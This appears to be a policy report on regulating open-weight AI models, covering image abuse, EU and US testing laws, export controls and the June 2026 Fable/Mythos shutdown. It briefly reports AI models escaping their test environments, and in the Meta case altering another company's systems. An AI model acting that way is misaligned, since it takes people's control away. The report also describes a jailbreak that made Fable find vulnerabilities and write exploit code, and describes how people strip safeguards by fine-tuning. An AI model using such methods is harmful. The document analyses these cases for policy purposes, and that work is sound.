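Harm from open image models is well documented. The 2025 safety report cites several studies that found the open release of models such as Stable Diffusion significantly increased the creation of images of child sexual abuse and sexual images of people made without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues also point to incidents in several countries.

The total is harder to establish. People made fake sexual images long before these models existed, first with Photoshop and then with simpler AI tools. One Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. Kapoor and colleagues attribute "vast amounts" to the open models that followed but give no count. Much of this material circulates in private or encrypted channels, so any count would probably be too low.

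The marginal risk is nevertheless clear. Unlike the older tools, an open model can be fine-tuned to produce images of a particular person, and once someone shares the fine-tuned model, others can use it without any skill. Closed image services can block such requests, although their filters are imperfect. Many open models run on an ordinary laptop or phone, so withdrawing them is no longer realistic. Kapoor and colleagues think regulators can still act against models made specifically for abuse and against the distribution of the images, as some laws now try to do.

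The image models that caused this harm were far less capable than today's frontier models. A regulator that looked only at general capability would have missed them.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The industry letter of July 2026 argues that wide access helps defenders. The best example is Hugging Face's use of an open model to respond to the break-in by OpenAI's escaped models. *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) identifies the model as GLM-5.2. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said it had not compromised any customer data (*Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models*, 2026). But the case involved one expert company, so it doesn't show how a hospital or a small business would fare.

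Dario Amodei replied in the statement Anthropic published the same month. He agrees that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good, but sees no reason to assume that wide access to dangerous ones helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Biology worries him most, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case. He uses Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and produce Covid vaccines, as a comparison.

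The two arguments are compatible, since the letter's best evidence comes from software and Amodei's example comes from biology. A software company can write a fix and send it to every customer, sometimes within days. Defenders can also watch their own systems, which attackers can't easily do. But an attacker needs only one flaw, and many organisations are slow to install fixes. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and spend money on using them.

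The value of delay also depends on how long defences take to build. Open models trail closed ones by about four to seven months in hacking. That could be long enough to find and repair many software flaws, if closed developers let defenders use their models in the meantime. It is far too short to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine against an unknown virus. If the lag in biology is similar, a few months' delay won't protect the public unless the defences are already well advanced.

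The added harm also depends on who can use the model. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models need expensive hardware and expert staff, so at first the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. But a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for people who couldn't have removed them themselves. Defenders can share their tools in the same way. The outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders adapt faster, which the framework does not estimate.

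Incident records could largely settle the dispute over cyberattacks. Investigators would need to record which model an attacker used and whether it ran on the attacker's own machines, on a rented host or through the developer's service. Researchers could then compare attacks before and after a major open release, ideally including groups that had not adopted AI. They would also need to measure how quickly defenders find and repair flaws with the same model. If repairs speed up more than successful attacks, the industry's argument is right for software. If break-ins rise first among organisations slow to install fixes, wide access is helping skilled defenders but harming everyone else.

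In biology, uplift studies can measure only how much open models help attackers. Measuring how much they help defenders requires realistic exercises that time how long it takes to detect an outbreak, develop a treatment and deliver it, with and without open models. Amodei's argument would be much weaker if these models cut the whole process from years to weeks. Faster drug design alone would not weaken it that much if trials and manufacturing took as long as before.

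Victims of abusive imagery gain almost nothing from having the image model themselves. They are protected by detection and removal, so an open model helps them only if it improves those. Hotlines and platforms could find out how much harm open release adds by tracing samples of the imagery to the tools that made it and recording how quickly they remove it. They would also need to count how often removed images reappear, because fast removal does little for victims if the images are back online the next day.

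## Testing and approval before release

Incident records help only after someone has used a model to do harm, and by then nobody can take the weights back. A rule meant to take effect earlier has to apply to the developer, who is normally the only one with the weights before release.

Lawmakers who require testing and approval before release must decide which models to cover, what developers have to test, who judges the results, what result blocks a release and who answers for modified copies. Suppose an imaginary developer, Alder, is based in country X, where the law covers every model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Alder can estimate that figure before training starts, so it knows early that the law applies. It tests the finished model with the refusals removed, because users will be able to remove them, and sends the results to a state institute. If the altered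 model scores 80 or more on the danger scale, Alder may sell access through an interface but may not publish the weights. If it scores 75, Alder may publish them. Someone else might then fine-tune the published model until it scores 82, so lawmakers also have to decide whether Alder, that person or nobody is responsible.

The European Union and three American states have passed laws that include some of these steps, but none of these laws makes a developer wait for official approval.

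### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, including by offering it for download. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model generating text, images or video is general-purpose. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

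The text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page exempts open-source models from the documentation duties if the licence lets people use, change and share the model freely and the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use. Developers still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. Charging for the model ends the exemption. According to PPC Land, offering commercial users a second, paid licence counts as charging, and collecting personal data in return for access usually does too. Meta's Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0, could therefore qualify. Kimi K3 probably could not, because Moonshot wants large hosts to sign separate agreements.

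The exemption mostly reduces paperwork, and it does not apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match the most advanced models available. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that much compute, but if the Commission disagrees, the extra duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

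The extra duties are to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The developer runs the tests and is the first to judge the results. The Act sets no score that blocks a release. Under a voluntary Code of Practice, companies decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

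Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for the modified copy, as its provider, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This exempts nearly everyone who adapts a model for honest purposes, but also nearly everyone who removes safeguards. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to become a provider. The attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran against their filtered models used 305 million tokens, about one sixteen-thousandth of that amount.

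### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, wherever the company is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models released before August 2025, such as DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

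The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they follow copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also got questions about security, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release. For an open-weight model, the questions about theft and monitoring become largely irrelevant once the developer publishes the weights, so the question about outside testing is the main one that still applies.

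In September a European Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that a recall is the harshest measure the Act offers. A recall would work well against a closed model. If a model's weights had been published, the Commission could have the files taken off hosting sites and stop companies from selling the model in Europe, but it could not remove the copies people already have.

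The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In November, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and some researchers complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The letter asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including compute figures, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). At the time, the Commission was still gathering information about incidents at American laboratories.

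### SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

In the United States, California's SB 1047 came closest to an approval rule. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. The developer would have had to assess whether its model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage from attacks on infrastructure, and would have been barred from releasing the model if the risk was unreasonable.

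Under the bill, a company that spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a model became the developer of the result. Otherwise, the original developer had to take reasonable care over the modified version too. Because current safeguards are easy to remove, a company could hardly have met that standard if it published the weights of a seriously dangerous model. As a concession to open release, the duty to be able to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled.

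Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost, so it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did just as much damage.

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law a year later and relies on disclosure.

| Law | Status | Who is covered | Main duties for a developer that publishes weights |
|---|---|---|---|
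| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents |
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Assess, take reasonable care, withhold if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report incidents within 15 days |
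| RAISE Act, New York | From January 2027 | Large frontier developers, above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois | From January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

SB 53 makes no exception for open weights. It defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes offering it for download. Before publishing a model, a large developer must post a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also explain in its framework how it protects its unreleased weights, so publishing them on purpose is not a breach. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. If Meta promised never to publish a model above some danger threshold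 and then did, it could face that fine. Meta could avoid this by changing the promise first, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

The duty to report incidents is less effective for open models than for closed ones, because developers that publish their weights can't find misuse in their own records, as closed developers can, and have to learn of it from the police, the press or the victims.

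The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law by barring companies from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version is much closer to California's. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) puts the fine for a first violation at up to $1 million. Illinois also requires yearly outside audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the first that any state has required of large frontier developers. An auditor could discover that a company skipped promised tests, though possibly months after the company released the weights.

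These state laws all rely heavily on safety frameworks that the companies write themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria, observes that legislation increasingly uses them to hold companies to account. That is difficult when a framework is vague, because it contains few specific commitments that a company could break.

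### The American voluntary review

The Trump administration has set up its own review of new models, but little about it is public. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that it is voluntary and apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new start-up lobby, the Little Tech Association. They were fighting a different proposal, to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation, and MacCarthy thinks they won more than they should have.

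MacCarthy's main example is Meta. During a security test in the summer, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting version 1.2 from review just because Meta planned to publish it. Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems.

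Testing an open model can still be useful even if users can strip out its safeguards, because the test can include removing them, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss. MacCarthy instead defends testing by arguing that people can also remove safety features from closed models, by fine-tuning or distillation. This argument is fairly weak, since a closed developer can monitor its fine-tuning service and shut it off.

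MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail testing. Critics say a ban would stop only law-abiding companies, because everyone else would download the files anyway. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from Hugging Face or run them on rented cloud machines, and that American law can reach both. Enforcing the ban there would make a banned model harder to obtain, but people could still share it by torrent, as they did with LLaMA in 2023.

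There is no technical reason for the exclusion. CAISI helped test Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights, and it could presumably do the same for American open models if the administration wanted it to.

### Anthropic's statement of July 2026

The best-known proposal for mandatory testing came from the dispute over the industry's open letter. On 27 July, Amodei responded to the accusation of self-interest by saying that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

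Amodei's greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. This danger is the same whether or not that government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret for its army. A lesser worry is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave badly. Amodei thinks open-weight models may be riskier in these ways, wherever they come from. But forbidding American businesses to use them would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and would mainly protect American AI companies from competition.

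Besides limits on chips and large-scale distillation, Amodei asks for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would check for cyber and biological risks, and for alignment risks, meaning that a model might not reliably do what its developers intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei wants testing to establish whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it, rather than have a law assume the answer. Testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too.

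The proposal treats open and closed models alike, but the same test would probably affect them differently. If a closed model is found to be dangerous, its developer can add filters, monitoring and account checks and then release it. Developers of open models currently have no comparable remedy. The rule could therefore block the most capable open models while allowing the release of equally capable closed ones. That may be the right outcome if the danger is real, but it helps explain why Anthropic's critics were not reassured.

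### Other designs for a release test

In July, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also made a proposal, which Clark describes in *Import AI 465*. It would create a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-run and federally supervised regulator of American stockbrokers. Laboratories would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and review could become a legal requirement once the tests had proved effective. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees an emerging consensus in the industry that third parties with some link to government should test frontier models.

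For open-weight models, much depends on whether a review period is counted from the model's launch or from the publication of its weights. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching it, so a 30-day review that began at launch would have had 19 days left when the weights were published. A rule for open models should count back from the date the weights are published.

In November Amodei set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. This power could matter more for open developers than for closed ones, because a model that nobody trains has no weights to publish or leak. But it requires officials to predict what a model will be able to do, and they could stop useful models because of a bad forecast.

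Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose replacing the choice between publishing and withholding a model with several tiers of access. Most models could still be released openly. A model that exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to credentialed researchers, the way UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other people could experiment with the model in sandboxes without getting the weights. Government safety institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

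The sandbox is safer than the other restricted channel, which gives researchers the weights. If 500 researchers each have an independent 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. These figures are invented, but they show why a channel that distributes the weights must stay very small if the model is not to become public eventually. Medical databases have the same weakness, though a leak of patient records does not give the public a new tool.

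### What open-weight developers test now

Few developers of open models come close to what these proposals require. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND in May 2026, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation standards they propose, and most met none. Because these standards are only proposals, the developers of the other 36 families broke no rule by not meeting them. Some of the models may also have been too weak to need thorough testing. But if these practices continued, almost all developers would be unprepared for a law based on such standards.

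Grades for safety in general are no better. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. DeepSeek and Mistral are known for open weights. Mistral came last, although it is based in the EU and reportedly committed to the Code of Practice. Anthropic came first, partly for its transparency, so the grades reflect what companies disclose as well as what they do.

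OpenAI's test of gpt-oss shows how much discretion remains even when a developer takes testing seriously. The nonprofit METR (2025) reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that the company had at least partly dealt with all six urgent ones. But OpenAI had not published clear criteria for its "High" danger level. Results fell below the expert baseline on only one of four biology tests, ProtocolQA, which asks about mistakes in laboratory procedures, so METR thought that test seemed especially important to the verdict. If the law required such tests, a company could dispute a borderline result for months unless the regulator had fixed the pass mark beforehand.

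Companies also judge similar models differently. In May 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might pose a risk related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek updated its open R1 model the same month, and according to Özcan and colleagues, the new version beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks and had minimal restrictions. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but nobody outside the companies could tell. Common tests would at least make such comparisons possible.

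### Developers abroad

The AI Act applies to a Chinese company that offers its model in Europe, and the Commission can fine it or shut it out of the market. These penalties matter to companies with European customers, and many Chinese companies have them. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) describes European firms moving work to Chinese models, with Siemens building Alibaba's Qwen into its industrial software. But a company that earns nothing in Europe can ignore the fine, and Europeans can still download its model files from elsewhere.

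The American state laws have a similar gap. State officials may find it hard to collect a fine from a foreign developer that has no assets or business in the state. Under the maximum rule, a testing law that stops American models but not equally capable Chinese ones does not lower the public level.

MacCarthy proposes making the tests a condition of access to the American market for every model. That would give Chinese companies a reason to take part and the US government something to offer in talks with Beijing. It could work for companies that want American hosts to pay them, as Moonshot does, but it works less well for a developer that publishes its weights for prestige or to please its own government.

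Regulators can also test foreign models without permission once the weights are public. Chang (2026), in *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models*, reports that the EU was testing Chinese models in October to learn their capabilities and limits. Such tests come too late to prevent a release, but hospitals, banks and software companies can use the results to decide what to prepare for. However, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can behave differently from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

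### Models trained with less compute

Compute thresholds are popular because a company can measure its compute before it knows what its model can do. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it trains on. DeepSeek's technical report for V3, the model from which it made R1, gives 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Yet R1 was only about four months behind the best closed models when it came out.

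Distillation makes the problem worse, because the developer gets part of the benefit of somebody else's training run. The AI Act's recitals count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but they do not mention the compute another company used to train the model that produced it. The New York bill of June 2025 would have covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. This would have caught the expensive cases if developers admitted where their data came from.

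Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would then cover many harmless models, and training methods would keep improving. Using compute as a first filter and capability as the test is more sensible, and the Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP allows this. A regulator could run a short set of private tests on any model that looks strong on public benchmarks and order a full evaluation if the model does well. If a developer offers a model through an interface before releasing its weights, the regulator could run the short tests in between. It would have to be quick, and a developer that released the weights on the first day would leave no time for them.

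### Dangers that testers miss

A dangerous model can pass a test because the testers did not think of an attack, had too little time or used poor tools. Users may also find better ways to use a model long after its release. With a closed model, the developer can respond to the discovery. Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, so a danger that testers missed would soon be within reach of non-experts.

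Even a good test fails fairly often over time, because a single wrongly approved model sets the level of capability available to the public. Suppose developers submit two dangerous models a year and the test has a 90% chance of catching each one. The chance that it catches all ten in five years is 0.9^10, or 35%. If the test has a 98% chance of catching each model, that figure rises to 82%. A testing rule is therefore much better at delaying dangerous releases than at preventing them permanently.

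Staged release would catch some of the errors. The developer first offers the model through an interface and watches for unexpected uses while it can still decide not to release the weights. Moonshot's eleven days were a short stage of this kind, though it had commercial reasons for selling K3 first. A longer stage would reveal more, but the developer's filters still apply on the interface, so it can't reveal everything people would try without them. That is another reason to build a margin of safety into the threshold.

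### The burden on small developers

The largest companies can most easily afford testing, a point the law firm Mishcon de Reya makes about Amodei's plan in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). The firm thinks exempting less capable models is the right structure, but does not want AI laboratories alone to decide which models are exempt. It also thinks a threshold based on capability is easier to justify in law than a rule aimed at openness.

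California and New York impose their heavier duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million. This threshold is simple to apply and spares universities and most start-ups. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A young company with rich investors can train a leading model, give it away and earn almost nothing, and such companies gain the most from publishing. Exempting them would leave out some of the most important releases.

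A regulator can also reduce the cost by paying for the expensive tests itself, as the British and American institutes did when they examined Kimi K3, and by requiring only a short screening for weak models. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that evaluations under the AI Act should give meaningful information about risk without an excessive burden. Public testing needs staff, however, and a unit of 36 people would soon become a bottleneck if it had to test every capable model. The delay would hurt small developers more than the fee, since a rival's model may overtake a start-up's own while the start-up waits three months for a verdict.

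## Export controls and bans on published weights

Export controls can stop a transfer much faster than a testing law can, because officials can sometimes impose them by sending a company a letter. US export controls rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The usual reason for applying them to AI is that adversaries can use American systems to build up their own military and economic power (Cremean, 2026).

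The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover transfers of information as well as shipments of goods. Emailing a controlled design to Germany is an export, and showing it to a German engineer in Ohio can count as a "deemed export" to Germany.

### How publication ends export control

The export regulations exclude most technology and software that the owner has made available to the public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links this exception to the First Amendment and notes that American sanctions law has a similar exception for "informational materials".

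The exception has an odd result for AI models. Suppose BIS controls the unpublished weights of a model made by Alder, the imaginary developer. Alder then needs a licence to send the weights to a single company abroad, but if it posts them for anyone to download, they become published information and the control no longer applies.

An export licence names a recipient, but a developer who posts a file for anonymous download doesn't know who the recipients are. The legal forum Just Security points out that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of every user, which would end open access. To block foreign downloads of an open model, a government therefore has to stop its open release at home too.

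BIS could narrow the exception for model weights, as the government did for encryption software in the 1990s, but it would have to defend the change in court.

### The January 2025 rule

The Biden administration restricted exports of model weights for the first time in its last week in office, through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the rule required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule covered exports to every country of the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but excluded open-weight models. Tech Policy Press's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* says they were excluded because weights cannot be contained once published.

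Open models also affected which closed models the rule covered. A closed model was exempt if its developer had trained it with less compute than it would take to match the best open-weight model. If matching that model took 2 × 10^26 operations, for example, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 needed no licence. This made sense, since restricting a model's weights achieves little when people can download a better model. But it also meant that each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models.

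A closed model built on an open one came under export controls only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. If a company had taken an open model trained with 1.7 × 10^26 operations and privately trained it with 3 × 10^25 more, the total would have been 2 × 10^26 and the threshold 5 × 10^25, so the company could have sent the new weights abroad without a licence. Fine-tuning an open model for hacking would have taken a tiny fraction of that threshold.

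Companies never had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models, as Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported. BIS did not formally remove the rule until 19 November 2026, as part of a new regulation on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that the rule was never enforced, so there is no record of how well a licence requirement for weights works.

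### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Trump administration used export law against two closed models in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

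After learning of Amazon's report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order as covering every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

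The company complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said the same standard would halt nearly all new releases in the industry. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the directive, The Next Web (2026) reported. On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

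By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards for testing.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the shutdown reduced the danger. Every model the company tested could reproduce the disputed exploit, including weaker Claude models and Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this finding, but if it is correct, the directive withdrew a closed model while anyone could get the same code from an open one.

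The order also cut off allies. The European Union had negotiated for weeks over access to Mythos and lost it within days of Anthropic's offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Chatham House also criticises the exclusion of foreign AI safety institutes, because governments need shared evidence about what such models can do.

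### Whether access to a model is an export

The directive was an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found no precedent for one that applied to all foreigners everywhere.

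Commerce cited two legal grounds. One was its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might serve foreign military intelligence, which applies to particular countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for concern about those countries, but doubts that this could justify a licence requirement for a user in, say, Canada.

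The larger doubt was whether Anthropic had exported anything. When a foreign customer sends a question to a server and gets an answer, the weights stay on the server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress in June 2026, would have given BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that authority.

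According to the Harvard Law Review, Commerce probably couldn't treat access to a model as an export on the grounds that it lets foreign companies distil the model and so obtain much of the technology. The regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the form a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. The same reasoning probably applies to access that makes distillation possible.

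Another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for making a controlled item, might themselves be controlled technology. But the directive restricted the models as a whole and identified no such answers.

### Control before and after publication

The Commerce Department has its strongest legal case for controlling the transfer of unpublished weights to a foreigner, which is probably a release of technology. Its case is weaker for access to a hosted model, and it has almost none for weights that are already public, although a regulator would want roughly the reverse.

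The June directive worked within hours because one company controlled both models. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, the directive would have come after three days of downloads, too late to recall the model or add the new filter to every copy.

Commerce could also easily reverse the directive by sending another letter. If the directive was a mistake, customers lost 19 days.

A letter sent shortly before a planned release might therefore be the closest thing in current American law to an emergency power to stop the release of open weights. Officials would need to learn about the release in time, and the developer would have to be within reach of American law. Moonshot could ignore such a letter unless its weights contained enough American technology to bring them under the regulations, which would be hard to show. The letter would also test the exception for published information,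 because it would use export controls to block a publication that would free the weights from those controls.

### The debate over Chinese models

Since July 2026, the argument in Washington, set off by Kimi K3, has mostly been about models coming into the country. Officials considered ways, short of a ban, to make Chinese models harder for American companies to use, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays Axios's reporting. The options included procurement limits, cybersecurity warnings and the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence.

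The Entity List is an awkward tool for this purpose. It restricts what Americans send to a listed company but doesn't directly forbid them to download the company's files. Z.ai is on the list under its older name, Zhipu, but the House Homeland Security Committee describes Z.ai's newest model as publicly available. A listing doesn't remove weights from the internet, though it can make American businesses wary of working with a developer and cut the developer off from American chips.

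Diplomacy has also limited its use. In June an interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

Treasury sanctions would go further, because they can forbid Americans to do any business with a company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions were "on the table", and another proposal would have made companies liable for hosting Chinese models, Lawfare reported. Liability could persuade a cloud company to drop a model it may legally offer, because a single major lawsuit could cost more than the modest income from that model.

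The clearest measure so far applies to the government's own computers. The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they have. The order is dated 24 July, but the government did not publish it until 20 October. The notice includes "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order does not cover national security systems.

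Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that private computers and personal use are also unaffected. Agencies may struggle to comply even on their own machines, because a supplier can build DeepSeek's weights into a product without saying so.

China's Ministry of Commerce protested the next day that the United States was stretching the idea of national security to suppress competitors. Its statement, carried by Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), also condemned recent American sanctions over alleged "theft of trade secrets" but did not name the companies affected.

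In mid-October there was still no general ban on Chinese open-weight models, and the government had not used the Entity List to punish the alleged distillation of American models (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation, which included document requests to Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor. They found that use of Chinese models was spreading among American businesses and was hard to track. They first recommended building American alternatives and finding out which models are in use.

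Few people defend a broad ban on open models, even among those who want stricter rules. MacCarthy, who would ban models that fail safety tests, calls banning all open models "a terrible idea".

### Who a ban can reach

A national ban would affect the people who hold or run a model very differently:

| Who has the model | What an American ban could do | Where it would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | Stop purchases and order removal | Models hidden inside other products |
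| American hosting providers | Make them delete the files and stop selling access | Customers who load their own copies on rented machines |
| American companies | Forbid use, with audits and fines | Models that someone has altered and renamed |
| People with private copies | Very little, short of searching their computers | Nearly all of them |
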